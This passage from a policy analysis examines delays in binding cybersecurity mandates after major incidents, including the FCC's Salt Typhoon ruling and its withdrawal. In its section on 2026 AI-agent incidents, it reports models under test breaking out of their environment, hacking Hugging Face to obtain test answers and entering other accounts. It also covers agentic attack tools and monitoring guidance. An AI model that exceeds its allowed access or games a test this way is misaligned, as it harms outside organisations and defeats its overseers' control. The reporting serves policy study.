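The FCC published a proposed rule alongside the ruling to give specific requirements a firmer legal basis. The rule would have covered telephone companies and many others, including broadcasters, cable systems, satellite operators and internet providers. Each would have had to write and carry out a plan identifying its cyber risks and the controls it used against them. A senior officer would have had to sign the plan, and the company would have had to certify every year that it had created, updated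 and implemented it.

Companies could have designed their own plans, for example by following NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework, but the FCC proposed to treat an unreasonable plan as a violation. TSA took a similar approach for pipelines in 2022, except that pipeline operators need TSA's approval for their plans.

The comment period was to start when the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the proposal. It never published the proposal or the ruling, according to the notice of withdrawal (FCC, 2025).

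### The withdrawal

Commissioner Brendan Carr, who had voted against the ruling, became chairman days later when President Trump took office. On 18 February 2025 three trade associations for wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to rescind the ruling. On 20 November the commission voted 2–1 to cancel both the ruling and the proposed rule.

| Step | Date | Delay from 26 September 2024 | Effect on carriers |
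|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ruling reported | 6 December 2024 | 71 days | None |
| Ruling takes effect | 16 January 2025 | 112 days | Duty begins |
| FCC votes to rescind it | 20 November 2025 | 420 days | Duty ends |
| Senators introduce a bill | 24 September 2026 | 728 days | None |
| Committee reported to have advanced the bill | 18 November 2026 | 783 days | None |

The majority gave three main legal reasons for withdrawing the ruling. First, it said the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules it has adopted, and that only courts can enforce the statute directly. Second, section 105 covers interception within a carrier's switching premises, whereas the ruling applied to the entire network. Third, courts have mostly read "intercept" to mean capturing a message in transit, but passwords and multifactor authentication also protect stored data.

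The second argument is probably the strongest. The FCC was right in January that weak office systems can expose well-protected switches, but that does not change the statute's wording. The third is weaker because the November order itself cites an appeals court that doubted the limit to messages in transit. No court appears to have ruled on either majority's reading of section 105.

The majority also objected to the policy. The ruling applied the same broad duty to every carrier, whatever its size or risk, and didn't tell carriers which flaws to fix first. The FCC had adopted it without asking for public comment, five days before the change of administration. Carr said intelligence officials had told him that regulation would discourage companies from cooperating.

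Commissioner Anna Gomez, the only dissenter, answered that the FCC could have fixed a vague and rushed ruling by taking comments on it. She had proposed a bipartisan rulemaking, but her colleagues declined. The majority's position is hard to reconcile, because it held that notice-and-comment rulemaking was the proper way to implement CALEA but cancelled the proposal that would have started one. It said it preferred targeted rules to a single rule for all FCC licensees.

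The FCC had just finished one of those targeted rules. In late 2024 it proposed requiring cybersecurity plans from undersea cable operators, and it adopted the requirement in August 2025. A rule for every carrier would have attracted more opposition, but the cable rule suggests that the FCC can complete a security rule in under a year when its majority wants one. Gomez pointed out that the cable rule would not have stopped Salt Typhoon.

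### What the carriers promised

The majority relied heavily on a letter of 16 October 2025 from the same trade associations. The associations wrote that carriers were patching faster, reviewing who could log in remotely, blocking unnecessary outbound connections and searching harder for intruders. Carriers had also set up a new centre for sharing threat information and a forum for the security chiefs of American and Canadian providers.

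Much of this overlaps with what the ruling expected. The two sides disagreed less about what carriers should do than about whether the government should be able to punish those that don't. The letter set no penalties, and it described many of the measures as steps that some providers had taken "where practical and commensurate with the risk". A carrier that stops taking these steps breaks no rule. Commissioner Olivia Trusty, who voted for the withdrawal, said the FCC would hold providers accountable through monitoring and enforcement, but the withdrawal removed the most direct legal basis for doing so.

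USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) argued that the ruling had made it harder for companies to protect their networks. A security team facing a capable attacker needs to change its methods quickly, and a detailed rule could get in the way, but it is less clear how a requirement to change default passwords would do so.

### The 2026 Senate bill

On 24 September 2026, two days short of two years after the start date, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) describes a working group of carriers, suppliers, experts and agencies inside the Commerce Department. The group would have 18 months from the bill's passage to write best practices for the industry, and would review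 them every two years or after a major incident. Carriers could also choose to seek certification from an outside assessor.

All of this would be voluntary. Cruz contrasted the bill with "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated". Warner, who had called two years earlier for minimum security standards in health care, described the bill as "a good start". Starks also reported that some officials blame public apathy for the lack of telecom rules. The hackers didn't cut off anyone's phone service, so most customers had no reason to notice the intrusion.

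Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill in November while Democrats boycotted the meeting (Johnson 2026, *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*). The boycott left the bill's prospects unclear despite its Democratic co-sponsor. Democrats will control the committee from January, and bills that have not passed by then lapse with the current Congress. Even if the bill became law in December 2026, the best practices would not be due until mid-2028, and carriers would not have to follow them.

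The FCC is unlikely to act sooner. At the same meeting the committee advanced a nominee who would give Republicans a 3–1 majority on the commission.

### Britain and Canada

Britain already had binding security rules for carriers when Salt Typhoon became public. Its Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 followed a review prompted largely by concern about Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, and detailed regulations took effect in October 2022. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a carrier up to 10% of its turnover. The law was not a response to Salt Typhoon, but it is relevant to the American argument that carriers cannot work under mandatory standards.

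Canada's government introduced a bill in 2022 that would let ministers order carriers to secure their networks. The bill lapsed in January 2025, and the government reintroduced it that June. Because the first version preceded the Salt Typhoon campaign, the bill counts as a rule already in progress.

### Delay and lifetime

The delay measures how quickly a mandate arrives, but not how long it stays in force. A mandate's lifetime runs from the day it first binds anyone to the day it stops binding anyone, whether a government repeals it, withdraws it or lets it expire. For a mandate still in force, only a minimum lifetime is known, just as only a minimum delay is known for a censored case.

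The FCC's ruling came after a delay of 112 days and lasted 308 days. It counts as both the first binding order and the sector-wide mandate, for the same reason that California's equally broad duty counted after Mirai. Only TSA's July directive for pipelines reached a whole class of companies sooner. If one accepts the November majority's legal argument, the FCC arguably never had the power to penalise anyone under the ruling. In that case there was no binding instrument, and Salt Typhoon is a censored case with a delay of more than two years and two months.

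The two figures can lead to opposite judgments of the same response. Judged by delay alone, the FCC did much better than HHS did after Change Healthcare. But by 5 December 2026, 800 days after the campaign became public, carriers had been under the duty for only 308 of those days, and it no longer applied.

The reason a mandate ended also matters. CISA's order to disconnect SolarWinds' software ended after agencies had done what it required, so ending it did little harm. The FCC withdrew its ruling while officials were still warning about the same hackers. Similarly, OMB dropped the software attestations before anyone had seriously checked them.

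Companies can often tell when a rule is likely to be short-lived. The incoming chairman had voted against the ruling, so from the first day carriers had good reason to expect a reversal. Replacing old routers can take years, and a carrier would have been unwise to base that decision on a duty that might be withdrawn within months. The ruling may therefore have had less practical effect than even its 308-day lifetime suggests.

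## The AI-agent incidents of 2026 and the response so far

People carried out the attacks in all eight earlier cases, even those that relied heavily on malicious software. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI models had broken into another company's servers while OpenAI was testing them. By 6 December, 143 days after the breach became public, the best-known responses from companies and the US government were promises, advice and proposed laws, none of which bound an AI developer.

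### Three kinds of incident

Attacks involving AI agents differ in who is responsible, and so in whom a new rule would have to bind. Politicians and journalists often discuss them all together.

Some attackers hijack an agent or steal its credentials. In August 2025 hackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer potential customers. Access tokens let one program use another without a password, and Drift's gave access to its customers' sales databases. Google's security researchers warned that the theft might affect more than 700 organisations. The agent had not malfunctioned, but its access to many companies' records made it a valuable target.

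Other attackers run AI agents themselves. In autumn 2026 hackers used Artex and Cairn, two programs that direct AI agents through an intrusion, against governments and companies in several countries.

An agent can also exceed its limits while its developer is testing it. OpenAI's models did this when they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

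| Incident | Who broke in | Whose practices a rule would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Drift token theft, August 2025 | Hackers holding the agent's tokens | Suppliers of agents, and companies that connect agents to their data |
| Artex and Cairn intrusions, autumn 2026 | Hackers running their own agents | The organisations under attack, and possibly the makers of the tools and models |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Models under test at OpenAI | AI developers |

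A rule written for one of these incidents would do little about the others. An audit of OpenAI's test systems would not stop a criminal with a copy of Artex, and a duty on hospitals to install patches faster would not have kept OpenAI's models inside their test. The autumn intrusions probably did more damage than the Hugging Face breach, but the breach matters more here because it started much of the political debate and raises the newest legal question, what a developer must do to contain its own agent.

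### The Artex and Cairn intrusions

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 1 December, names Artex, Cairn and three similar programs. An attacker describes a goal in ordinary words, and the program's agents turn it into commands and carry them out. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, quotes an FBI warning that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. Canadian officials handled cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it.

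CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving these programs at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, but would not say how many federal agencies were affected. Greig also lists recent breaches at the Defense, Treasury and Justice departments, the FBI and the CIA, but does not say that the attackers used these programs, so the scale is uncertain. Incident-response firms told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. AI tools may explain much of that increase, but the figures are not broken down by cause.

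CISA's alert is only advisory. An emergency directive like the one after SolarWinds would have been hard to write, because the attackers run these programs on their own computers and agencies have no product to disconnect. CISA also says that the programs exploit the same weaknesses as before, only faster and on a larger scale, so it recommends the familiar remedies of patching, multifactor authentication, network segmentation and good logging. The alert refers to a June 2026 directive that already required federal agencies to patch. For private companies, all of these measures were only recommendations.

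### What the models reached at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production systems and moved through them over a weekend. The company did not yet know who was responsible. It said the attack fit the industry's forecasts of an "agentic attacker".

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had left a test environment and taken answers to the test from Hugging Face's production database. The company had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could break into computer systems. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to see the models' full ability. OpenAI said the evidence suggested that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

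The delays below are counted from 16 July. Counting from 21 July, when the public learned that a developer's test had caused the breach, would shorten each by five days.

The known harm was small compared with the eight earlier cases. The models accessed a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and confirmed that its published software was clean. Tampering could have been far more serious, because developers build products from these files and might have passed altered ones on to their customers, as SolarWinds did with its update. At the time of its disclosure, Hugging Face was still checking whether the breach had exposed customer or partner data.

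OpenAI's update of 28 July added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other online services. They used two of the accounts and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI found a few more such cases in other tests, but none on the scale of the Hugging Face breach.

Hugging Face's investigators tried to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. It said this was not an argument against safety filters. But a legal duty to make models refuse hacking requests would need an exception for defenders, and somebody would have to decide who qualifies.

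### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI tightened the configuration of its research systems and accepted that this would slow research. It promised stronger protections during training and testing, including closer monitoring. It deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and barred its researchers from using it. It also reported software flaws to the vendor and gave Hugging Face's security team access to models under a programme for trusted defenders.

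The security company CrowdStrike helped investigate what the models had done. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, agreed to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. By 26 August OpenAI had published its own report on the failures behind the breach (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*).

In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made several further reports that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In OpenAI's case, these systems included US and Australian government websites. Some of these events may have happened before OpenAI's July changes, so the reports don't prove that the changes failed.

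In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It also decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

These measures go further than most of what governments required after the earlier cases, and OpenAI adopted the first of them within days. But they depend entirely on OpenAI. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the company's executives, to keep releases on schedule, had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. A company that controls its own safeguards can relax them for the same reason, and outsiders might not find out.

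*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Nobody can check that estimate, because it rests partly on how poorly the companies monitored their tests.

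### The responses by date

| Date | Days from 16 July | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | 5 | OpenAI takes responsibility and announces its first changes | Voluntary |
| 26 August | 41 | OpenAI's report on the failures is public | Voluntary |
| 17 September | 63 | Press reports that the Senate blocked a "kill switch" bill | Not adopted |
| 29 September | 75 | Six companies sign an accord with President Trump | Voluntary |
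| 29 September | 75 | An objection stops Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill | Not adopted |
| 16 October | 92 | Federal agencies' guidance on securing AI tests | Voluntary |
| November | 108 to 137 | House members publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act | Proposal |
| 2 December | 139 | House subcommittee hearing | No legal effect |
| 3 December | 140 | White House publishes the six companies' deadlines | Voluntary |

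None of these is binding. A state or foreign regulator may have issued a little-noticed order citing the incidents, so this list does not rule one out. On the known record, there was still no binding rule on 6 December 2026, after 143 days, so the case is censored. By comparison, TSA issued two binding directives within 73 days of the Colonial Pipeline shutdown becoming public.

Two state actions came close to being binding security rules prompted by the breach. On 9 September, day 55, California's governor signed laws that set up ways to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, but legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, well before the breach. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, but any order would bind only OpenAI.

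### The White House accord

President Trump had little enthusiasm for new rules. Earlier in September he had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and on 19 September he pledged that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia.

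According to Lau and colleagues, the companies agreed to set up internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, hire independent auditors, and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they also promised to try to stop their AI tools from breaking into systems or using them in unintended ways. That promise responds directly to the summer's incidents. Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution, in a way", but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it.

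The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- by 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

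If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have hired auditors by day 168. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and merely aiming to hold a meeting is a weak commitment, even for a voluntary agreement.

The plan improves on the software attestations that followed SolarWinds in one respect, since an auditor could look inside an AI company's test systems, whereas nobody routinely checked what vendors signed. But a vendor that lied on the form risked prosecution, while an AI company that ignores a bad audit apparently risks nothing more than embarrassment if the audit becomes public.

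The promises could gain some legal force indirectly. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might bring a case against a developer that publicly claimed to meet the accord but did not. But vague promises are hard to enforce this way, and the SEC dropped its similar claim against SolarWinds.

Voluntary cooperation also carries a legal risk. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI agreed. Four paying subscribers to AI chatbots soon filed a proposed class action, arguing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The suit concerns the slowdown, not the accord, and it may well fail. But competitors that agree among themselves to hold back are more exposed to such claims than those obeying a law.

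The accord covers six companies. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them, and neither are the foreign developers whose models anyone can download.

### The October guidance

On 16 October, Johnson reported that CISA, the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department centre for AI standards had issued new guidance, the government's most detailed so far on how AI companies should secure their test environments. The agencies wrote that the summer's incidents called for ordinary cybersecurity practices but also raised "novel considerations", mainly because the AI systems act on their own and are skilled at hacking.

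The agencies advised developers to:

- build technical barriers into test environments, and use separate monitoring tools to check that models don't reach systems or privileges they shouldn't have;
- search those environments for signs that agents are leaving notes for one another or communicating in secret;
- write policies on when to shut down a model or a test;
- require senior executives to learn the risks before they decide to pause or restart a project;
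- work with independent, external auditors.

The agencies warned companies against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress earlier that month that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI for this, because a test produces far more data than people can read. Developers could reasonably reply that human reviewers would miss most of what happens. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop preferred a combination of human oversight, technical barriers and AI monitoring, which is close to what the agencies recommended.

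Another dispute concerns who should do the auditing. Critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Organisations like METR know more about how models behave, and security firms know more about investigating break-ins, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face probably needs both. The guidance lets companies choose their auditors, and the accord appears to do the same.

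On 20 October, SecurityWeek covered ten voluntary practices for AI-agent incidents, which may come from the same guidance or a companion to it. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

The guidance could matter more later if a government wants a starting point for binding rules on AI developers. After Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds, officials built mandatory requirements on existing voluntary texts.

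### The bills in Congress

Senators tried twice in September to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (17 September 2026), the first attempt failed. That bill was the AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by Republican John Kennedy.

The second attempt came on 29 September, the day of the White House accord, when Senator Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Lau and colleagues also say that Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills that month. Five days before the objection, Warner and Cruz had introduced their telecom security bill,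 which relies on voluntary best practices.

These failures are weaker evidence about support for the bills than a lost vote would be. Most senators never had to take a position, and unanimous consent is a poor way to pass any measure that an industry opposes. But the slower route of bipartisan talks was not going well either. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. In the House, the Speaker promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

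In November two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published their outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, and to disclose how they use AI to do research on its own. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. The act would also require AI companies to set up channels to work with the government and outside researchers on safety and security.

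A law like this would be binding, but it might not be a sector-wide mandate as defined here. If each company could write its own framework with no minimum content, the law would enforce the company's promises without requiring any particular safeguard. TSA dealt with this problem in its pipeline directive by setting the outcomes operators had to achieve and approving each operator's plan.

### New duties or existing law

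On 2 December a House Oversight subcommittee heard arguments over what Congress should do about the year's AI-driven hacks. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes Democrats promising investigations and new limits on AI companies from January. The article attributes the Hugging Face breach to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI's statement names only its own models, and Anthropic's incidents appear to have been separate.

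Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for rules requiring companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking ability before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and give independent evaluators enough access to check that safeguards work. Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said companies building models capable of such breaches must also be responsible for securing the systems they run.

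Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology stressed that the 2022 incident-reporting law still had not taken effect, so the government sees only fragments of what happens in private companies (White 2026, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). The public learned about the Hugging Face breach because both companies chose to disclose it.

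Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know where current law falls short before Congress writes more. He cited laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the FTC, urged Congress to "put our existing laws to work" and said the FTC could investigate developers' security practices. He also objected to calling the agents rogue, because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the tests. He said the law can require those people to take reasonable care.

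Plummer's side has a strong point about the main criminal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who intend to access a computer without permission. In many of the reported cases nobody asked the agent to break in, so prosecutors would struggle to prove that intent. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has suggested amending the Act to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. That would close the gap but could also discourage companies from disclosing incidents or running tests that reveal what their models can do.

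Under Chilson's approach, a regulator could penalise carelessness without proving that anyone meant to cause harm, and could act quickly because it would need no new statute. But the FTC's trouble with the vague word "reasonable" in the LabMD case gives reason for doubt, since no regulator has said what reasonable care means when a company tests a model that can hack. Chilson partly allowed for this, telling the subcommittee that regulators could define a clear duty to reduce grave risks from advanced AI if current law gives developers too little reason to prevent catastrophic harm. The two sides are therefore closer than they sounded, and disagree mostly about whether regulators should wait for enforcement to fail before defining that duty.

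Burlison also questioned whether a regulation that takes two or three years to write can suit a technology that will have changed by the time it takes effect. His estimate is fair, though some rules take longer. CISA is still finishing a reporting rule that Congress ordered in March 2022. But some duties would probably stay relevant for longer. Telling a regulator about an escape, letting an outsider inspect a test environment and keeping a model's test away from other companies' systems would still make sense if models were very different in 2029. Detailed technical instructions are most likely to go out of date, as TSA found with its first pipeline controls.

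## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments issued a binding order after seven of the eight incidents, and six of those orders came within four months. Only four incidents led to a sector-wide mandate. The table below shows delays in days from the start date. A plus sign marks a delay that was still running on 5 December 2026.

| Incident and start date | First binding order | Sector-wide mandate | Compliance date | Channel | Content | Mandate still in force? |
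|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 21 Oct 2016 | 707 | 707 | 1,167 | California statute | Security controls | Yes |
| SolarWinds, 13 Dec 2020 | 0 | 2,183+ | About 1,275 (attestations) | CISA emergency directive, then purchase conditions | Disconnection, then signed statements about controls | No mandate, and attestations ended on day 1,867 |
| Colonial Pipeline, 8 May 2021 | 19 | 73 | 20 (reporting), 79 (controls) | TSA emergency directives | Reporting, then controls | Yes, renewed yearly |
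| Log4j, 9 Dec 2021 | 1 | 1,049 | 2,193 (scheduled) | CISA standing directive, then EU regulation | Patch order, then controls | Yes, but main duties start in 2027 |
| Optus and Medibank, 22 Sept 2022 | 81 | 1,535+ | 82 | Australian statute | Higher penalties | No mandate, but penalties remain |
| MOVEit, 31 May 2023 | 2 | 1,284+ | None | CISA standing directive | Patch order | No mandate |
| Change Healthcare, 21 Feb 2024 | 1,018+ | 1,018+ | None | Unfinished rulemaking | Controls (proposed) | No mandate |
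| Salt Typhoon, 26 Sept 2024 | 112 | 112 | 112 | FCC ruling on a 1994 statute | Security controls | No, withdrawn on day 420 |

The table omits the AI-agent incidents of 2026, so that the record used to judge them does not already include them.

A fast first order did not mean a mandate would follow quickly. SolarWinds had the fastest first order but has had the longest wait for a mandate. The orders on days 0, 1 and 2 all came from CISA and covered only federal agencies. The first orders that applied to private companies took 19, 81, 112 and 707 days.

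The quick orders also required things that were easy to specify, such as disconnecting a product, installing a patch, reporting incidents or paying a larger fine. Rules requiring security controls took longer. California and the FCC saved time by imposing a broad duty and leaving most of the details to companies, while TSA had its own voluntary guidelines to draw on. The EU wrote the most detailed law and took the longest of the four.

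### Why a simple average is too low

Four of the incidents led to mandates, which took 73, 112, 707 and 1,049 days, an average of 485 days, or about 16 months. The other four still have no mandate, though between 1,018 and 2,183 days have already passed. If those four mandates had all arrived on 5 December 2026, the average across all eight incidents would be 995 days. None did, so the true average must be higher than that, and more than twice the 485-day figure.

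The Kaplan–Meier estimate deals with this by using each case for as long as anyone has observed it. It gives S(t), the estimated share of incidents that still have no mandate t days after the start date:

S(t) = ∏(1 − d/n)

Here d is the number of mandates that arrive on a given day, and n is the number of cases still waiting just before that day. ∏ means that the terms for every such day up to t are multiplied together. A censored case counts towards n through its last day of observation.

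| Day | Event | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | TSA orders pipeline controls | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 112 | FCC ruling takes effect | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.750 |
| 707 | California adopts its device law | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.625 |
| 1,018 | Observation of Change Healthcare ends | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 1,049 | EU adopts the Cyber Resilience Act | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.469 |
| 1,284 to 2,183 | Observation of MOVEit, Optus and Medibank, and SolarWinds ends | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.469 |

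The Change Healthcare incident had led to no mandate after 1,018 days, so the calculation counts it as still waiting when California acts on day 707. Nobody yet knows whether it will have led to one by day 1,049, when the EU acts, so the calculation leaves it out at that point and four cases remain.

By this estimate, a quarter of incidents lead to a sector-wide mandate within a year, and slightly more than half do within three years. The median delay is 1,049 days, or two years and ten months, which is when S, the estimated share of incidents without a mandate, first falls below one half. S then stays at 47% because none of the mandates arrived later.

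*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of the exceptions that programmers add to rules for detecting attacks, had the same problem. It used the Kaplan–Meier method because most of the exceptions had never been removed, which left the median duration undefined. It instead reported the average time an exception stayed in place during its first three years. The same calculation here gives 789 days, so an incident spends on average about 26 of its first 36 months without a mandate.

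### How much eight cases can show

The estimates are very uncertain. Greenwood's formula, the usual method, gives the standard error of S as S multiplied by the square root of the sum of d/(n(n − d)) over the days on which mandates arrived. On day 1,049 that sum is 1/56 + 1/42 + 1/30 + 1/12, or 0.158, so the standard error is 0.469 × √0.158, or 0.187. The 95% range, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 10% to 83% of incidents still having no mandate. The same method gives a range for the median that starts at 112 days and has no upper limit. Even these ranges are approximate, because the formula works poorly with so few cases.

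How the cases are classified matters almost as much. If the SolarWinds attestations counted as a mandate on day 640, the final share of cases without a mandate would fall from 47% to 33%. A stricter definition would exclude the EU's Act, because the EU announced it before the Log4j flaw became public, and the FCC ruling, because it may never have been enforceable. The share would then be 75%, and there would be no median time to a mandate.

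The estimate also assumes that recent cases are as likely to produce a mandate as older ones were at the same age, which is doubtful. Change Healthcare drops out of the calculation early only because it is recent, and the current US administration is less willing to regulate than the one that responded to Colonial Pipeline. If Change Healthcare is less likely than average to produce a mandate, the true share without a mandate is higher than 47%.

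Choosing famous incidents probably also makes mandates look more common than they are. An essay on Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, makes a similar criticism of research on slow federal rules, arguing that hand-picked cases cannot support general conclusions because they may not represent the rest. If the list also included four less famous incidents that were equally harmful, led to no mandate and were at least three years old, the final share without a mandate would rise from 47% to 66%. Leaving out MOVEit, which is on the list because no mandate followed it, would lower the share to 38%.

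### Testing the explanations

Emergency powers plausibly explain the speed of the Colonial response, in which TSA used one to order security controls in 73 days. After SolarWinds, CISA used its emergency power on the first day, but that power covers only federal agencies, and no sector-wide mandate has followed in almost six years. An emergency power therefore helps only if it covers the organisations with the weakness. Regulators can also act without one. The FCC had no comparable emergency power but still imposed a duty on carriers after 112 days by reinterpreting an old law.

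The good-cause exception to public comment gives most US agencies a weaker emergency route. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 116 major rules (those with the largest economic effects) that agencies put into force between January 2013 and January 2025 without proposing them first. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. Many of the 116 responded to the COVID-19 pandemic, and outside the pandemic years agencies issued no more than ten such rules a year. HHS was one of the heaviest users of this route, but it chose the ordinary one after Change Healthcare.

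Having a regulator seems to help, since pipelines and telephone carriers each had one and both had a mandate within four months. But health companies also had a regulator, with a security rule dating from 2003, and the Change Healthcare attack has led to no new mandate. A mandate is also possible without a regulator, as in California after Mirai, although that took almost two years.

Visible disruption does not consistently explain how quickly binding rules follow an incident, though journalists and politicians tend to favour that explanation. The fuel queues after Colonial support it, but Change Healthcare is again a counterexample, because the attack held up payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country for weeks without quickly producing binding rules. Salt Typhoon cut off nobody's phone service, yet the FCC acted faster than any other body except TSA.

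The effect of an existing draft is harder to test, because there was one in almost every case. TSA had its guidelines, NIST had a software framework, the EU had announced a product law, and an earlier Australian government had published a bill with higher privacy penalties. California is the clearest exception, since it had no bill in progress when Mirai struck. HHS had published a plan to update its security rule two months before the Change Healthcare attack, and it still has not finished the rule. Drafts probably influence what a government requires more than when it acts.

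A change of government is a better explanation for why mandates end than for why they are slow to arrive. The Trump administration cancelled the software attestations, and the FCC's new majority withdrew its ruling. The pipeline directives are the counterexample. According to DHS (2025), the board that reviews them approved both renewals in the summer of 2024, under President Biden. A Federal Register notice of January 2026, a year into President Trump's term, still describes the directive on security controls as mandatory. In Australia, a change of government may have helped, since the new government passed a tougher version of the penalties its predecessor had proposed but not passed.

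The timing of a rule within a president's term matters too. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) describes several tools that incoming administrations have used since 2017 to undo their predecessors' rules, including the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent rules. Revesz, who until January 2025 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, found that the Biden administration tried to protect its priorities by publishing important rules by about April of its last year. HHS issued its proposal after the November election, and the FCC adopted its ruling five days before President Trump took office, so neither had that protection.

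GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2018) found that the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations published about 2.5 times as many economically significant rules in presidential transition periods as in comparable periods at other times. An agency that responds to an incident by starting work on a rule in the third or fourth year of a president's term is therefore likely to finish it either in the transition period or under a different president.

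The best single explanation, narrower than any of these, is whether a regulator already had authority over the whole sector and could use it without first taking public comments. Both mandates that arrived within a year came from such a regulator, and none of the other six incidents appears to have had one. But this explanation was devised to fit the table, so the table cannot also be used to test it.

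Eight incidents are too few to separate five explanations, especially when Colonial fits four of them. A proper test would need many more cases. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, describes a study by Daniel Carpenter of how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review about 450 drugs between 1977 and 2000. With that many cases, Carpenter could compare the effects of political influence, media coverage and the wealth of patients' organisations.

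### How long US rules usually take

The pending cybersecurity rules look less unusual compared with other federal rules. In a 2009 study, GAO examined 16 rules from four agencies and found that they took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final text. The averages were just over one year at the SEC, just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency and seven at the FDA. One FDA rule on drug labels took almost 14 years.

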